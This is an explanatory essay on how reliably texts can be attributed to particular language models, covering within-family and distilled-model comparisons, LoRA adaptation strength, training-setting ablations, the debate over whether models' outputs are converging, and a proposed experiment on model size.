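Two models that differed almost ninefold in size were harder to tell apart than two models of the same size from different releases. The gap is only five percentage points, but each figure is based on about 1,600 answers, so it is probably real. Meta credited new post-training methods for the improvement in Llama 3.3, so even this comparison may reflect post-training more than generation. The effects of size and release also don't simply add together, because the pair that differed in both was slightly harder to tell apart than the pair that differed only in release.

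Among the Llama models that Modarres and colleagues tested, a change of generation was easier to detect than a change of size. They conclude that this is often the case, but other families vary too much to make it a rule. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, could be told apart 94.4% of the time, and two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash only 66.7% of the time. Two pairs that differed in size but not in generation fell between these figures, at 70.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite and 79.4% for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini.

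Models in the same family share some habits, and those habits can't be used to tell them apart. *FAID* (2025), a study of AI-text detection, compared the length of texts that five models wrote from 2,000 prompts based on scientific papers. Three versions of Gemini all wrote short texts of similar length, while the Llama and GPT models varied more. A short text would be some evidence that Gemini wrote it, but almost no evidence of which version did.

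The differences within a family are also easy to remove by editing. Paraphrasing the text and removing formatting, capitals and punctuation reduced accuracy to about 55% both for the two sizes of Llama 3.1 and for the two 70B releases, so an investigator with only one edited text could do little better than guess.

Closely related models are much easier to tell apart when many unedited texts are available. Suppose 51 answers all come from the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or 70B, and the classifier is right about each one 61.4% of the time. If its errors are independent and equally common for both models, the model it picks most often will be the correct one about 95% of the time. A company checking which of two models a supplier is running could easily collect that many answers, but someone investigating an anonymous letter may have only one text.

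### Students, teachers and small adaptations

A student model picks up much of its teacher's style, so the two might be expected to be especially hard to separate. Modarres and colleagues tested three such pairs, where guessing would again be right half the time:

| Teacher | Student | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B | 74.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Mistral NeMo Minitron 8B | 99.6% |

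Each of these comparisons pairs a teacher with a student derived from it, but the student is always smaller and may have had different post-training. Nvidia made the two Minitron models by removing parts of the teacher and training what was left to match the teacher's predictions. Each student was easier to tell from its teacher than Llama 3.1 8B was from Llama 3.1 70B.

The Mistral result may have little to do with distillation. After the researchers deleted formatting, capitals and punctuation, their counts of layout and length still separated that pair 98.4% of the time, although almost nothing was left to count except length and repetition. The student's answers must have been much longer, shorter or more repetitive than the teacher's. A base model, which has had no post-training, could easily differ from a finished one in this way. Nvidia published both versions of this student, and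 the paper's table lists the teacher as "Mistral-NeMo-Instruct" but the student only as "NeMo-Minitron-8B". If the researchers used the base version, the 99.6% mostly reflects its lack of post-training.

The other two results are still well above chance, although strong judges attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude. A student can be easy to tell from its teacher when labelled samples of both are available, and still be mistaken for the teacher when there are no samples of the student. Modarres and colleagues' classifier had learned from labelled texts by both teacher and student, whereas the judges of Kimi K3 had probably seen few or no labelled examples of its writing, so Claude was the closest match available to them.

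To study even closer relatives, Modarres and colleagues adapted Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original parameters alone and learns a small set of changes to add to them. They trained each model on 1,200 examples from one of two collections of mathematics problems, then varied how much of the learned change they applied:

adapted parameters = original parameters + α × learned change.

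With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = 1 it has the full adaptation. For example, if a parameter is 0.50 and the learned change is 0.10, the parameter becomes 0.52 at α = 0.2 and 0.60 at α = 1. The researchers used seven strengths from 0.05 to 1 and asked every version the same general questions as before. They kept the size, design, original training and direction of the change fixed, so only the strength of the change could make two versions of a model write differently.

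Training on mathematics changed how the models answered general questions. Using wording alone, a classifier distinguished the adapted versions of Llama from the original 60.2% of the time on average, and those of Qwen 70.5% of the time. The adapted versions became easier to tell from the original as the adaptation strength, α, increased. Versions with neighbouring values of α were much harder to tell apart, with accuracies of 51.5% for Llama and 56.5% for Qwen. A developer could therefore change a model's style considerably through many small updates, even though a single text would rarely show whether it came from before or after any one of them.

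### Changing one training setting at a time

Published models almost always differ in their training data, or at least in details their developers don't disclose, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one difference. Suzuki and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own small models on the same 100 billion tokens. In each experiment, they trained three models that differed in one respect, then tested whether two classifiers could identify which model had written a text. One classifier used only how often each token appeared, and the other, a neural network, could also use word order. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

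| What differed | Token counts | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Size (0.5B, 1B and 3B) | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Random seed | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Weight decay | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Initial weights only | 38.0% | 39.9% |

The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and weight decay controls how strongly training pulls them towards zero. The random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the texts.

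Size made the largest difference to the neural network's accuracy but little difference to token counts. The small and large models evidently used much the same words at similar rates but combined them differently, so a list of each model's most common words would be a poor way to tell them apart. Even the neural network needed a million texts per model to reach 55.6% accuracy. All of those were base models, without the post-training that seems to matter so much in the Qwen families.

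Suzuki and colleagues also fine-tuned three copies of one base model on the same instruction examples in different orders, and the neural network could still pick the right copy 40.3% of the time. Two developers who fine-tuned the same open-weight model on the same examples in different orders would therefore get models with slightly different styles.

As the researchers continued training on the same data to a trillion tokens, models that differed only in their initial weights, or only in the order of the texts, became steadily harder to tell apart. Traces of the initial weights may last longer inside a model than in its writing. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a test that feeds two models sequences of random numbers and compares which parts of their final internal representations stand out. Even late in training, models from the same training run show a weak correlation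 that is still higher than the level for unrelated models. The test could help establish a model's ancestry, but it requires access to the parameters, so it can't identify which model wrote a text.

### Similar answers from different laboratories

The best-known evidence that models are converging comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models from many developers 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time", and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They turned every answer into an embedding and measured the similarity of pairs on a scale where 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. Answers to the same request by different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

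Some of the similarities were word for word. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 answers most similar to each other and found that they came from about eight models on average. If every model had a completely separate style, all 50 would have come from the same model.

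Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind*, objected that answers to unrelated requests are too easy a comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same question share a subject and vocabulary. Jiang and colleagues call that comparison a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range that Jiang and colleagues found between models.

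Some of the effect remains in the harder comparison. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, which compared repeated answers by the same model, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8. The models also clearly favour some ideas. When 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models were relabelled, 90.2% of them compared time to a river. However, people have made that comparison since antiquity, and neither study has a usable sample of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

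Finding eight models in the top 50 also looks less extreme when compared with the number expected if all 25 models wrote in exactly the same way. The 50 most similar answers would then be like a random draw from all 1,250. Any given model would be missing from such a draw about 12.5% of the time, so the draw would contain about 25 × 0.875, or 22, models. Eight is between complete separation and complete mixing, somewhat closer to separation.

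Classifiers and strong language models can still identify the source of a text, which is evidence against complete convergence. Desai and colleagues found that the best judges of late 2026 named the right laboratory for about 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Modarres and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they took half their prompts from a collection of requests that Jiang and colleagues had built. On two samples from that collection, a classifier trained on other prompts told eight models from different families apart 84.2% and 81.4% of the time, against 12.5% for guessing. Although the two studies used different models, similar answers to open-ended requests evidently do not prevent attribution.

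Both findings can be true because attribution only requires a model's answers to resemble each other more than they resemble another model's. Sun and colleagues measured this for the five chat systems of 2024, using a score from 0 to 1 for how many words two answers to the same prompt share. The average was 0.499 for answers by different systems and 0.660 for answers by the same system. If both figures rose by 0.1, the systems would write more alike, but the gap that helps to identify them would stay the same.

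Two models' answers may also converge in their ideas while still differing in small choices of wording. If both models compare time to a river equally often, a reader would probably notice the comparison, but it is no evidence for either model. Suppose the rest of the answer contains 30 independent features that the reader would probably miss, each 1.2 times as likely to appear in the right model's answers as in the other's. Together, these features favour the right model by 1.2^30, or about 240 to 1.

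### An experiment on size alone

None of these studies shows whether larger models are harder to attribute when everything else is equal. Suzuki and colleagues came closest, but they tested whether a classifier could tell three model sizes apart, not whether two developers' models become harder to separate as both grow. Their models were also small, and models of different sizes cannot start from identical weights.

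There is a theoretical reason to expect size to have different effects in different cases. If two models are equally likely to have written a text, the accuracy of the best possible classifier is

best accuracy = 1/2 + D/2,

where D measures how far apart the models' probabilities for all possible texts are, from 0 for identical models to 1 for models that never write the same text. An accuracy of 61.4% for the two sizes of Llama 3.1 means that D is at least about 0.23. It could be higher, because a better classifier might find differences that this one missed.

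Pre-training moves a model's probabilities closer to those of its training data, and a larger model can usually get closer. If two models learn from the same data, D should shrink towards 0 as both improve, which fits Suzuki and colleagues' results with longer training. If they learn from different data, D should approach the difference between the two datasets, which may be large, so larger models from different laboratories could stay easy to tell apart or even become easier. Post-training complicates this prediction because it deliberately moves a model away from its original data.

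An experiment to test it could work like this:

1. Create two training recipes, A and B, with different collections of text and different post-training examples, to stand in for two laboratories.
2. Use each recipe to train models with 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters. Keep the tokenizer and the general design the same, and train three copies of each model with different random seeds, which makes 24 models.
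3. Ask all of them the same questions with the same sampling settings, and cut the answers to the same length.
4. At each size, train a new classifier on the same number of answers to separate A from B, and test it on new questions.
5. At each size, also measure how well a classifier can separate copies that differ only in the seed.
6. Choose one size and change only the age of the training text, then only the post-training.

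If accuracy in step 4 fell steadily from 1 to 64 billion parameters, size itself would be making the two recipes harder to tell apart. Step 5 would show how much of the remaining difference is due to chance variation between training runs, and step 6 would measure the changes that usually come with larger size. The excerpts should be short, perhaps 50 words, because with longer ones the classifier could be right 99% of the time at every size, which could hide a real change.

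Researchers would also have to decide how much text to train each model on, because developers usually train larger models on more. Running the experiment once with a fixed amount and once with an amount that grows with the model would separate the effect of size from the effect of more text. Training 64-billion-parameter models six times or more would be too expensive for most universities. Researchers could start more cheaply with the Pythia models, which the research group EleutherAI published in 2023 in sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They could compare these, size by size, with another published family of base models, although that would leave out post-training.
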